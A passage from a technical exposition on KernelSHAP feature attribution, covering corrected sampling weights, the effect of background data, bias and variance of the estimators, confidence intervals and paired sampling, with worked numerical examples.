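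The four-feature game shows the effect in isolation. In 22 draws, each single feature and each trio comes up twice on average, and each pair comes up once. If the counts matched these averages exactly, the regression would return the Shapley values. If {1} came up only once and {2,3,4} three times, while all the other counts matched, the estimates would be 7.75, 8.75, 3.75 and 3.75. These differ from the Shapley values even though the sample still contains all 14 coalitions, and so all the information needed for an exact answer.

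Olsen and Jullum found that ignoring the counts and giving each sampled coalition its kernel weight performs poorly unless the sample contains nearly all coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the kernel weight of a coalition of five. In 100 random draws, only about 7 of the 252 coalitions of five features appear. Each of these has to represent about 36 coalitions, but its kernel weight accounts for only one, so mid-sized coalitions would have too little influence on the regression.

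Their solution is to replace each count by its expected value, given that the coalition came up at least once. Before the draws, the expected count of S is L·p(S), and the probability that S appears at all is 1 − (1 − p(S))^L. When S does not appear its count is zero, so the expected count among samples that contain S is the first quantity divided by the second. The factor L is the same for all coalitions and drops out, which leaves the weight

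w(S) = p(S) / [ 1 − (1 − p(S))^L ]

For a coalition that is almost certain to appear, the denominator is close to 1 and the weight is close to the kernel's. For a rare coalition, the denominator is approximately L·p(S), so the weight is approximately 1/L regardless of the coalition's size. In the ten-feature example, a single feature now has only about 2.2 times the weight of a coalition of five. If the estimator also adds complements, (1 − 2·p(S))^(L/2) replaces (1 − p(S))^L.

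These weights depend only on L and the size of the coalition, so two sampled coalitions of the same size count equally. They are not exact even when the sample contains every coalition. In the 22-draw example, they would give about 7.3, 8.9, 3.9 and 3.9. When every coalition has been sampled, the exact kernel weights are the right choice, and Olsen and Jullum say that one would naturally switch to the exact solution.

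Olsen and Jullum tested the correction with purely random sampling in complementary pairs and with the SHAP library's enumeration. They also repaired the library's incomplete pairing. An earlier version of their paper, *Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), already combined corrected kernel weights with changes to how coalitions are selected. They computed the Shapley values from all 2^d coalitions and measured each strategy's mean absolute error against them, using equal numbers of distinct coalitions.

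Their first experiment used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on simulated data with ten features. They explained 1,000 predictions, repeated the sampling 500 times, and varied the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9. Random sampling without complements gave the largest errors. Pairing the half-size coalitions clearly improved on the library's strategy, and correcting the weights reduced the errors further. With corrected weights, 100 to 500 of the 1,024 coalitions were enough for a mean error between 0.01 and 0.1. For comparison, the predictions differed from the average prediction by 1.2 to 1.6 per feature. At a correlation of 0.9, random sampling with complements but without corrected weights needed almost all coalitions to reach the same accuracy.

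A second experiment used a linear model with 20 features, about a million coalitions and 150 repetitions. The corrected strategies again had the smallest errors. They needed between 2,000 and 300,000 coalitions for a mean error between 0.003 and 0.01, and stronger correlations required more. Drawing coalitions until enough different ones appeared was slow. Collecting all the coalitions took about 81 million random draws in complementary pairs, but only 2.3 million when the program enumerated the outer sizes first.

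The ranking was similar on real data, where a random forest predicted the quality of 99 red wines from 11 measured properties. Repairing the pairing made no difference because 11 is odd, but correcting the weights did. The best strategies reached a mean error of 0.003 with about 800 of the 2,048 coalitions. The predictions differed from the average by only 0.04 per feature, so this error is small but not negligible.

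Across the experiments, the library's enumeration with complete pairing and corrected weights needed 50 to 95 percent fewer coalitions than basic random sampling to reach the same accuracy. It needed 25 to 50 percent fewer than random sampling with complements, and 5 to 50 percent fewer than the library's own strategy. Purely random sampling with complements and corrected weights was nearly as efficient, so most of the gain over the older strategies came from the corrected weights.

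The experiments accounted for correlations between features when simulating missing ones. Olsen and Jullum expect similar savings with other value functions, which is plausible because the correction does not depend on v, but they did not test this. They also have no proof that their weights are the best possible. Another way to avoid repeats is to sample without replacement, as the later method Leverage SHAP does.

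### Differences between implementations

Implementations of KernelSHAP can return different values for the same model, input, and reference values for missing features. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, stays closest to the basic algorithm and implements KernelSHAP as LIME with different settings. It draws a coalition size, then the features, and gives every draw a weight of 1. It does not enumerate all coalitions of a given size or add the complements of sampled coalitions. It imposes the constraints approximately by giving the empty and full coalitions a weight of 1,000,000 each.

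Captum uses 25 samples by default, two of which are the empty and full coalitions. This is far fewer than the SHAP library's default, and too few to determine the regression coefficients for more than about two dozen features. An image can have thousands of pixels, so Captum's documentation recommends grouping the inputs into a small number of features, such as image patches. One of its examples uses 200 samples for 16 features.

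The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values by default for up to eight features. With more features, it enumerates some coalitions and samples the rest in complementary pairs, in repeated rounds. By default, it enumerates the two outermost coalition sizes at each end for 9 to 16 features, and only the outermost size at each end for more than 16. It draws each sampled coalition's size from the kernel and then chooses the features at random, as in the basic algorithm (source code, *utils kernelshap*). The package fixes the number of enumerated sizes in advance, whereas the SHAP library derives it from the budget.

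The Python package shapiq builds its KernelSHAP estimator on a general class for regression-based approximations and restricts it to Shapley values. An example notebook from SHAP solves the full regression by enumerating all 2^d coalitions, with a weight of 10,000 for the empty and full ones. For a model with few features, this calculation is a useful check on any of these packages, because they should all closely match it when they use every coalition and no penalty.

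## Background data and how missing features are simulated

Most models need a value for every feature, so KernelSHAP simulates a missing feature by replacing its value with another one. The replacements usually come from a set of reference rows called the background data. These rows define the game that supplies the coalition values, and the regression returns that game's Shapley values. Two analysts can therefore use the same package, evaluate every coalition and apply no penalty, yet get different attributions for the same prediction because they fill in the missing features differently.

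Three definitions of v(S) are common, where x is the input being explained:

- Single baseline: one reference input supplies all the missing values, as in the earlier examples.
- Marginal expectation: v(S) is the average output over K hybrid inputs, one for each background row. This is KernelSHAP's usual choice.
- Conditional expectation: v(S) is the average output over inputs that have the same values as x on the features in S.

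The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual baselines: a vector of zeros, the population mean, a row from the training data, or one suited to the input type, such as a blurred image. With any single baseline, a feature whose value in x equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, because switching it changes nothing. If the baseline is a black image, for example, black pixels get zero attribution even when the model relies on them.

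### Averaging over rows and using the average row

A background of many rows and a baseline equal to their mean look similar, but they define different games. Take a model that multiplies two features, f = x1·x2, and the input (2, 3), for which the output is 6. With two features, φ1 is the average of v({1}) − v({ }) and v({1,2}) − v({2}), and φ2 is the corresponding average for feature 2. Four choices of background give these results:

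| Background | v({ }) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Both rows | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Their mean, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.625 | 3.125 |

With both rows as background, each coalition value is the average of the values in the two single-baseline games. By the linearity axiom, each Shapley value is then the average of the two single-baseline Shapley values, so φ1 is the average of 3 and 2. The same holds for K rows. Sundararajan and Najmi define the marginal version as the expected attribution when the baseline is drawn at random.

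Using the mean row averages the inputs before the model runs instead of averaging the outputs afterwards. The two methods agree for a linear model but not in general. In the example, they differ only for the empty coalition, where averaging the outputs gives 0.5 (the average of 0·0 and 1·1) and using the mean row gives 0.25 (0.5·0.5). The mean row therefore leaves an extra 0.25 to divide equally between the two features.

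The gap comes from the correlation between the two features, which are both low in one row and both high in the other. If the background also contained (0, 1) and (1, 0), the features would be uncorrelated and the mean row would give the right answer for this model. A gap can also occur without correlation, for example in a model that squares its only feature.

### The assumption of independent features

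Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation and then simplify it in two steps. If the features are independent, knowing the features in S gives no information about the others, so one can draw the missing values from the whole dataset, which gives the marginal expectation. If the model is also linear, one can replace the missing features with their means, which gives the mean row as a single baseline. KernelSHAP therefore needs only independence to match the original definition when it uses a set of background rows, but it generally needs linearity too when it uses the mean row.

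Features in real data are rarely independent. All the missing values in a hybrid input come from the same background row, so they fit together, but they may not fit the values taken from x. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example with a table of loan applicants that lists each applicant's age and a life stage determined by that age. One applicant is 35, with the life stage "middle". When KernelSHAP keeps this applicant's age and takes the other values from a 63-year-old, the model scores a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

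Lee and colleagues computed the attributions from all coalitions and all background rows, without sampling. Life stage ranked as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. When they allowed only combinations consistent with the table's rules, its attribution fell to zero and age ranked as the most important.

The 0.23 still shows that the model uses the life-stage column, because a feature that the model ignores gets zero in the marginal game. But part of the number comes from the model's behaviour on impossible inputs, which its training data never covered. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other, partly because the model's output on such inputs has little practical relevance.

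The conditional expectation avoids impossible inputs, but it also gives a feature credit for what its value reveals about other features. Suppose two features are always equal in real data. The models f = x1 and f = x2 then make identical predictions on every real input. The conditional game splits the credit equally in both cases, whereas the marginal game gives all of it to the feature the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi found nonzero conditional attributions even for features with no influence on the output in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features had no influence. The conditional expectation is also hard to estimate, because few rows match x exactly on several continuous features. If x is a training row and none of its values occur in other rows, matching on any feature leaves only x, so all features get equal attributions. Analysts therefore have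 to model how the missing features depend on the known ones. Olsen and Jullum mention Gaussian distributions, decision trees and neural networks, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies pretrained models for tables. This modelling takes extra computation and adds error. The KernelSHAP regression works for either game, and the choice depends on whether one wants to know which features the model uses or which are informative about its prediction.

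### Reference groups

The choice of background also determines what an attribution explains. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly interpret attributions as contrasts: they explain why the model's output on this input differs from its output on the reference inputs. One of their examples is a model that recommends applicants to a moving company. It gives a score of 1 to men who are good lifters and 0 to everyone else. Among the applicants, 10 percent are women who are not good lifters, 40 percent are men who are not, and 50 percent are men who are. The attributions for a man who is a good lifter depend on the comparison:

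| Compared with | Attribution to "male" | Attribution to "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who is not a good lifter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A man who is not a good lifter | 0 | 1 |
| A man who is a good lifter | 0 | 0 |
| A woman who is a good lifter | 1 | 0 |
| All applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the applicants | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All four combinations, equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

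The model treats its two features alike, and this applicant has both. But with all applicants as the background, lifting gets nine times as much credit as sex, because 90 percent of the applicants are male and replacing the value for sex rarely changes it. Merrick and Taly point out that marginal attributions give too little credit to values that are common in the background.

The figures for all applicants are a weighted average of the comparisons with individual applicants. "Male" gets 10 percent of 0.5, or 0.05, and "good lifter" gets 10 percent of 0.5 plus 40 percent of 1, or 0.45. Someone checking the model for discrimination would learn little from the 0.05. Comparing the man with a woman who lifts equally well is more useful and attributes the whole difference to sex, although the data contain no such applicant.

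Giving all four combinations equal probability restores the symmetry between the features. This works well for a small made-up model, but with many features most possible combinations are unrealistic. Merrick and Taly warn that unusual inputs can then dominate the average and hide how the model behaves on ordinary ones.

The total that the attributions add up to also changes, because it equals the output on x minus the average output on the background. The total is 1 when the background is either of the women and 0.5 when it is all applicants. Whoever picks the background data can therefore shift the result without changing the model or the input. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the reference and the value function along with their attributions.

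### How many background rows

The marginal expectation averages over every row in the chosen reference group. This takes a lot of computation when the group is large, so most analysts use a random sample of K rows. The attributions are averages over these rows, so their variance is proportional to 1/K, and halving the typical error takes four times as many rows.

Suppose the full dataset for the product model consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1) in equal numbers. Each row gives a φ1 of either 3 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across rows. With 100 random rows, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The estimate of φ2 has no sampling error, because every row gives 3. The number of rows needed depends on how much a feature's attribution varies between rows, so it can differ between features.

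In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how the number of background rows affects the attributions for a neural network that predicts deaths in hospital from intensive-care records. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 rows, and explained the predictions for 13,476 patients with each background. The variance of the attributions for age, summed over all patients, fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Across the 21 variables in their table, the variance fell by a factor of 5 to 23 between 100 and 1,000 rows, broadly in line with the factor of 10 expected in theory.

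The order of the variables was less stable. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute attributions over all patients and compared the rankings from different backgrounds using two scores. The stricter score is based on how many pairs of neighbouring variables two rankings share, and the looser one on whether the same variables fall in the same quarter of the ranking. Both equal 1 for identical rankings. As the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, the stricter score rose from 0.43 to 0.64 and the looser one from 0.87 to 0.92. Variables in the middle of the ranking changed places more than those at the top or bottom.

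The SHAP documentation suggests 100 random rows. Yuan and colleagues recommend as many as computing resources allow, up to the whole training set. They studied one dataset and one model, using DeepExplainer, a SHAP method specific to neural networks, instead of KernelSHAP. The 1/K rule does not depend on the method, but the size of the fluctuations may differ with other datasets, models or SHAP methods.

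In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used KernelSHAP to explain each prediction five times, with a new background of 100 rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. One of their datasets, Give Me Some Credit, has ten features, so their budget of 1,024 covers every coalition. Differences between runs on this dataset must therefore come from the background rows.

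For the FT-Transformer neural network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9 percent of comparisons. The three most important features differed in 49 percent of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19 percent with 1,600. On two smaller datasets, of diabetes patients and German loan applicants, the most important feature changed in only 4 to 6 percent of comparisons. Even on Give Me Some Credit, the attributions themselves changed little, but many were so close together that a small change could reorder the features.

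### Summaries and compressed backgrounds

A carefully chosen background can represent a dataset with fewer rows than a random sample would need. A common method is to divide the data into K groups of similar rows with k-means clustering and use the centre of each group as a background row. KernelSHAP weights each centre by the size of its group.

A cluster centre is an average, so it has the same problem as the mean row. With a single cluster, the centre in the product example is (0.5, 0.5), which always gives φ1 = 2.625 and φ2 = 3.125. The correct φ1 is 2.5, so the centre is closer than a single random row, which gives 2 or 3. But its error of 0.125 is the same in every run, while random sampling reaches that typical error with 16 rows and becomes more accurate with more. Using more clusters also reduces the error, because the rows within each cluster become more alike.

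Hwang and colleagues found that k-means backgrounds greatly reduced the differences between runs. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, k-means attributions were on average three to eight times as far from the result with the full training data as those from 100 random rows. For a decision tree, the three most important features differed from the full-data result in 89 percent of comparisons with k-means and 6 percent with random rows. The decision tree gives the clearest comparison because some of the neural networks produced slightly different outputs in the full-data runs. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore not evidence that a k-means background represents the data well.

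Kernel thinning selects real rows instead of creating averaged ones. It chooses them so that the averages of many smooth functions over the subset are close to their averages over the full dataset. Coalition values are averages of the model's output, so the subset should reproduce them well if the model is reasonably smooth.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) compared kernel thinning with random samples of the same size in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. They explained neural networks on datasets with 7 to 23 features, repeated each experiment 33 times and measured error against the attributions from the full validation data. Kernel thinning reduced KernelSHAP's mean absolute error by 38 to 40 percent on four datasets. By the 1/K rule, a random sample would need about 2.7 times as many rows to match this, consistent with the factor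 of two to three that Baniecki and colleagues report across several explanation methods. Kernel thinning took less than a second to reduce 20,000 rows to 128.

Smaller errors don't always make the rankings stable. When Hwang and colleagues used kernel thinning for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, two runs still ranked different features first in 32 percent of comparisons, down from 42.9 percent. On the two smaller datasets, it did slightly worse than random rows. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 16 percent of comparisons with kernel thinning, versus 6 percent with random rows. Kernel thinning improves average accuracy with little computation, but individual rankings still need to be checked for stability.

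### Background error and coalition error

An estimate based on sampled background rows and sampled coalitions contains two errors. The background error is the difference between the exact Shapley values for the sampled rows and those for the full reference group. The coalition error is the difference between the regression's estimate and the exact Shapley values for the sampled rows. Evaluating more coalitions reduces the coalition error but not the background error.

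The product model has only four coalitions, so KernelSHAP evaluates them all and there is no error from sampling coalitions. But with one random background row, it still estimates φ1 as 3 or 2 instead of 2.5. A confidence interval for coalition sampling, as described in the next section, would have zero width and exclude the correct value.

The datasets that Hwang and colleagues used separate background error from coalition error in real models. On Give Me Some Credit, the budget covers every coalition, so all the variation between runs is background error. The German loan data have 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, but the budget covers only 1,024. Even with all 790 training rows as the background, the three most important features of two neural networks changed in about 9 to 13 percent of comparisons. Every run used the same rows, so this variation is coalition error. The differences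 almost disappeared for the diabetes data when the runs used every training row and every coalition.

Both errors occur in ordinary use. For one German applicant, FT-Transformer predicted bad credit risk with a probability of 94 percent. Over five runs with 100 random rows each, the attribution for the applicant's existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank ranged from second to eleventh. No feature was among the top three in at least four of the five runs. This case is extreme, since three features met that standard for the median applicant. On a heart-disease dataset with 278 features, where the library kept only ten features per explanation, two runs typically shared about half of those ten.

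Merrick and Taly use the division into single-reference games to calculate confidence intervals. A marginal attribution is the average of K single-row attributions, so its standard error from background sampling is their standard deviation divided by √K. KernelSHAP can provide this standard error without extra model evaluations, because it already runs the model on every combination of a sampled coalition and a background row. One can therefore solve the regression separately for each row, using the same coalitions. Without an L1 penalty, the solution depends linearly on the coalition values, so the average of the K solutions equals the usual estimate.

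The calculation requires randomly drawn rows. With k-means centres, the same formula would measure how much the centres differ from one another and would leave out the error from replacing each group of rows with its average.

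## Bias, variance and the unbiased version

The coalition error depends on the estimator's bias and variance. Both are easiest to study in the basic algorithm, which makes L independent draws and weights them equally. When d is large, few draws are repeats, so L is close to m, the number of different coalitions drawn.

### Why KernelSHAP is hard to prove unbiased

KernelSHAP computes β̂ = Â⁻¹·(b̂ − λ·1), where the matrix Â and the vector b̂ are averages over L draws. As L grows, Â and b̂ converge to their expected values A and b. Putting A and b into the formula gives the solution of the full regression, so β̂ converges to the Shapley values and KernelSHAP is consistent.

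With a finite sample, Â and b̂ are each correct on average, but the inverse of Â generally isn't. For example, a number that is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability averages 0.5, but its reciprocal averages 2.08 instead of 2. The formula also multiplies Â⁻¹ by b̂, which comes from the same draws, and the average of a product of related quantities generally differs from the product of their averages. Covert and Lee could not determine mathematically whether these effects cancel.

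Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, argue that KernelSHAP cannot be called unbiased. A sample might contain too few different coalitions to determine the coefficients (in the extreme case, every draw could be the same coalition). The regression then has no unique solution, so the average estimate is undefined. Such samples are very unlikely when L is large, and the argument does not show how biased the estimate is across samples that do have a unique solution.

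### Unbiased KernelSHAP

Covert and Lee's alternative uses A, the exact expected value of Â, which can be calculated because Â doesn't depend on the model. Entry (i, j) of A is the probability that a random coalition contains both i and j. The diagonal entries are 1/2, because a coalition and its complement are equally likely and exactly one of them contains feature i. The probability that a coalition contains i but not j is (d − 1)/d divided by the total kernel weight, which simplifies to 1/(2H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). The off-diagonal entries are therefore 1/2 − 1/(2H). With four features, H is 11/6 and these entries are 5/22.

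Unbiased KernelSHAP uses this exact A and samples only the vector. Entry i of the sampled vector b̄ is the average of zi·v(S) over the draws, minus v(none)/2. The estimate is

β̄ = A⁻¹·(b̄ − λ·1), where λ = (1ᵀ·A⁻¹·b̄ − T) / (1ᵀ·A⁻¹·1)

The only random quantity in the formula for β̄ is b̄, which enters linearly. The expected value of β̄ is therefore the same formula with b in place of b̄. This gives the Shapley values, so β̄ is unbiased at any sample size.

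The formula also has a much simpler form. Since A is a multiple of the identity matrix plus a matrix of equal entries, one can write out its inverse, and the estimate becomes

β̄i = T/d + 2H · [ average over the draws of (zi − s/d)·v(S) ]

Unbiased KernelSHAP uses the closed form of the full regression but replaces the sum over all coalitions with an average over sampled ones. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) proved in *SHAP-IQ* that this estimator reduces to a weighted sum of the sampled coalition values. SHAP-IQ is a sampling method for Shapley values and for interactions between features. For single features, it gives the same estimates as unbiased KernelSHAP on every sample when v(none) = 0. Otherwise the two agree only on average, because SHAP-IQ subtracts v(none) from every sampled coalition value, whereas Covert and Lee subtract half of it once, from the average.

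Estimates from the weighted sum average out to the Shapley values over all possible draws, but an estimate from a single draw can be far off. In the four-feature game with Shapley values 7, 9, 4 and 4, the equal share T/d is 6 and 2H is 11/3. Suppose the only draw is {1,2,3}, which has the value 12. Relative to the equal share, features 1 to 3 each gain 11/3 · 1/4 · 12 = 11, and feature 4 loses 11/3 · 3/4 · 12 = 33. The estimates are 17, 17, 17 and −27, which sum to 24, as efficiency requires.

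Covert and Lee give the covariance matrix of the estimates:

Cov(β̄) = (1/L)·C·Σ·Cᵀ, where C = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹·1·1ᵀ·A⁻¹) / (1ᵀ·A⁻¹·1)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of z·v(S) for a single draw. Multiplying a vector by C subtracts the average of its entries and scales the result by 2H. The variance is proportional to 1/L, or about 1/m when repeats are rare. In the four-feature game, feature 1's estimate has a variance of 196 for one draw, so its standard deviation is 14 for one draw and 1.4 for 100 draws.

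### The census experiment

Covert and Lee used KernelSHAP and its unbiased version 250 times each to explain one prediction from a census income dataset. They split the mean squared error into variance and squared bias, using a long run to approximate the true values. Variance made up most of the error for both estimators. KernelSHAP had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version.

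They then repeated the comparison on three datasets, with 100 predictions from each, 100 runs per prediction and 256 samples per run. The average results were:

| Dataset | Unbiased version: squared bias | Unbiased version: variance | KernelSHAP: squared bias | KernelSHAP: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0002 | 0.0208 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
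| German credit | 0.0026 | 0.2561 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

The unbiased version has the larger measured bias, which Covert and Lee attribute to estimation error. The results support this explanation. The average of 100 runs still has a hundredth of the variance of one run, and a hundredth of the unbiased version's single-run variances (0.0208, 0.0125 and 0.2561) is almost exactly the "bias" in the table. The experiment cannot show that KernelSHAP's bias is zero, but its square is below 0.00005 on all three datasets.

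The bias should be small, because when an estimator is a smooth function of averages, its bias usually shrinks in proportion to 1/L. The squared bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/L², while the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/L, so variance accounts for most of the error in large samples.

KernelSHAP's variance was lower than the unbiased version's by a factor of about 30 on the census data, 20 on the bank data and 1,000 on the German credit data. Variance falls as 1/L, so the unbiased version would need that many times more samples to match it. Covert and Lee therefore recommend the original estimator, and their comparison of sample sizes, which also covers paired sampling, supports this choice.

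### Where the variance comes from

Let u be the additive function whose coefficients are the Shapley values, and let r(S) = v(S) − u(S) be the residual. For a given sample, KernelSHAP's estimate is linear in the coalition values, and the regression recovers any additive function exactly once the sample determines the coefficients. The estimate therefore equals the Shapley values plus an error, which consists of the coefficients the regression returns for r alone.

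The unbiased version averages (zi − s/d)·v(S), so even the additive part of v adds sampling noise. For the additive game 7·z1 + 9·z2 + 4·z3 + 4·z4, KernelSHAP returns exactly 7, 9, 4 and 4 from any sample that determines the coefficients. The unbiased version's estimate for feature 1 still has a standard deviation of 2.1 after 100 draws.

In an even simpler game, every coalition, including the empty one, has the value 100. No feature contributes anything, so all the Shapley values are zero. Suppose that in 100 draws feature 1 appears 52 times and the other three features appear 50 times each. Covert and Lee's formula then assigns 5.5 to feature 1 and about −1.8 to each of the others, only because feature 1 appeared slightly more often than expected. KernelSHAP subtracts v(none) from every coalition value, leaving only zeros, so it assigns zero to all four features.

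Adding a constant to every value in the original four-feature game has the same effect. The table gives the sum of the four features' variances, scaled to a single draw. The figures for KernelSHAP are its large-sample variance multiplied by L.

| Constant added to every v(S) | Unbiased version | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 571 | 576 |
| 10 | 2,844 | 576 |
| 100 | about 122,000 | 576 |

This matters for models whose outputs are far from zero, such as one that predicts house prices. Subtracting v(none) from each sampled value, as SHAP-IQ does, removes the problem. Part of the gap that Covert and Lee measured may come from v(none), since their formula does not subtract it from each sampled value.

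The first row also shows that KernelSHAP doesn't always have the lower variance. In this game, the best additive function fits hardly better than an equal division of the total, so the residual is about as large as v itself. The much larger gaps in Covert and Lee's results suggest that their models were closer to additive. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found the same contrast in their finite-sample error bounds. Their bound for regression depends on the residual, while their bound for the unbiased version depends on all the coalition values.

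### Shifting the coalition values

Subtracting v(none) removes a constant, but coalition values also tend to rise or fall with the number of features present, s. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also subtract θ·s, where θ is a free parameter, before solving for the deviations from the equal share T/d. This has no effect on the full regression, but it changes the variance of estimates from a sample. The unbiased version stays unbiased for any fixed θ.

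Covert and Lee's unbiased version corresponds to θ = 0, apart from the treatment of v(none), and KernelSHAP corresponds to θ = T/d. The two estimators therefore differ in their shift as well as in their matrix. For the four-feature game, the total variances, again scaled to a single draw, are:

| θ | Exact matrix (unbiased) | Sampled regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 571 | 532 |
| 3 | 131 | 92 |
| 6 (= T/d) | 615 | 576 |

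For each θ in the table, the regression's variance is lower by 39. The choice of θ matters far more here, and the best of the three values is neither of the two in common use. Most of this game's value appears only when nearly all the features are present, so subtracting 6 per feature takes too much from small and medium-sized coalitions.

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues compared θ = 0 with θ = T/d for the unbiased version, using tree models whose exact Shapley values they could compute, and found that T/d gave smaller errors. T/d is a sensible default because computing it takes only the values of the empty and full coalitions, which every version evaluates anyway. A better θ may exist for a particular model, but finding it requires information about the other coalitions. In the same experiments, regression generally did better than the unbiased version.

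### The distribution of KernelSHAP's estimates

In 2021, Covert and Lee had no formula for KernelSHAP's variance. They observed that the variance multiplied by the number of samples stayed roughly constant as the sample grew, which suggests a 1/L rate, but they could not prove it. Mayer and Wüthrich supplied the missing result. They showed that for large L, KernelSHAP's estimates approximately follow a normal distribution centred on the Shapley values. In the notation used here, its covariance matrix is

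Cov(β̂) ≈ (1/L)·C·M·Cᵀ

where M is the expected value of r(S)²·z·zᵀ for one draw. The matrix C is the same as for the unbiased version, but M depends on the residuals instead of the full coalition values. For an additive game the residuals are zero, so the formula gives zero variance.

Mayer and Wüthrich tested the result on a four-feature game with v = exp(−0.5·z1 + 0.1·z2 + 0.8·z3 − 0.2·z4) − 1. They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536 draws. The standard deviations across runs closely matched the formula even at 256 draws, and the bias was negligible.

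However, this test is easy because the efficiency constraint leaves only three free coefficients, and 256 draws provide about 85 per coefficient. For a model with 100 features, the SHAP library's default budget provides about 23 draws per coefficient. The approximation may be less accurate in that case, but this test doesn't measure by how much.

### Confidence intervals

A 95 percent confidence interval for one attribution is approximately the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the unbiased version, each feature's estimate is T/d plus an average of L independent terms, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those terms divided by √L. Covert and Lee's matrix formula gives the same standard error, along with the covariances between features. A program can update either calculation after each draw without storing earlier draws.

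Fumagalli and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If σ² is the variance of one term and L is the number of draws, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(L·ε²). Setting this bound to 5 percent gives an interval of 4.5 standard errors on each side, more than twice as wide as the normal one. The bound holds at any sample size if σ² is known, but in practice one has to estimate σ² from the same draws.

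For KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee suggest solving several smaller regressions:

1. Divide the L draws into separate batches of ℓ draws each.
2. Solve the regression for each batch and calculate the covariance matrix of the resulting estimates.
3. Multiply this matrix by ℓ/L to approximate the covariance of the estimate from all L draws.

Suppose 2,000 draws are split into 20 batches of 100, and the 20 estimates for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error for the full sample is then about 0.5·√(100/2,000) = 0.11, and the interval is the full-sample estimate plus or minus 0.22. This takes no extra model evaluations, because the batches reuse the draws from the full regression. The reported attribution should come from the full regression, because averaging the batch estimates would retain the larger bias of small samples.

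Very small batches may not determine the coefficients, or may be too small for the 1/L rate to hold, but large batches leave few estimates from which to calculate a standard deviation. Even with 20 batches, the standard error is itself uncertain by about 16 percent.

Mayer and Wüthrich's formula doesn't require batches. One fits a single regression, calculates its residuals at the sampled coalitions, and replaces the expected values in C and M with averages over the draws. With few draws per feature, the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow because the fitted function adapts to its own sample, which makes the residuals too small.

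All of these methods assume independent draws, but the SHAP library does not sample coalitions independently. If an estimator adds complements, each coalition and its complement should count as one draw. Coalitions that the library always includes add no sampling variance of their own, so treating them as random draws would misstate the error. The formulas also do not account for uncertainty in which features an L1 penalty drops.

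Covert and Lee also use the standard errors to decide when to stop sampling. Judging whether one feature ranks above another requires the covariance of their estimates as well as the variances, because the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Since the attributions must sum to T, an overestimate for one feature has to be offset by underestimates for others, so the covariances are negative on average. Ignoring them tends to make a ranking look more certain than it is.

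## Sampling coalitions together with their complements

Paired sampling means also evaluating the complement of every sampled coalition. In a four-feature game, an estimator that draws {1} also evaluates {2,3,4}. The Shapley kernel gives a coalition and its complement the same weight, so adding the complements does not change what the regression converges to. Olsen and Jullum also call the technique antithetic sampling, a general simulation term for pairing random draws whose errors tend to cancel. In the paired strategy they describe, a coalition and its complement get the same regression weight, based on how often either was drawn.

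### Covert and Lee's theorem

Covert and Lee analyse pairing for unbiased KernelSHAP, where the estimate depends linearly on the sampled vector. They compare L independent draws with L/2 pairs, so both estimators evaluate equally many coalitions. Let Sᶜ be the complement of S, β̄ the estimate from independent draws and β̌ the estimate from pairs. Then

Cov(β̄) − Cov(β̌) = (1/L)·C·G·Cᵀ, where G = −Cov( z·v(S), (1 − z)·v(Sᶜ) )

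and C is the matrix from the previous section, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and rescales the result. Pairing lowers the whole covariance, or at least does not raise it, if G is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀ·G·w is never negative for any vector w. Under this condition, no attribution has a higher variance with pairs than with independent draws, and neither does any sum or difference of attributions. In large samples, the joint confidence region for all the attributions also lies inside the one from independent draws.

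Not every game satisfies the condition, so Covert and Lee prove a weaker result for all games, that the diagonal entries of G are never negative. A feature cannot be in both a coalition and its complement, so at least one of zi·v(S) and (1 − zi)·v(Sᶜ) is always zero, and their product is zero. Their covariance is therefore minus the product of their averages. These averages are equal because S and Sᶜ have the same probability, so the diagonal entry of G is the square of the average of zi·v(S).

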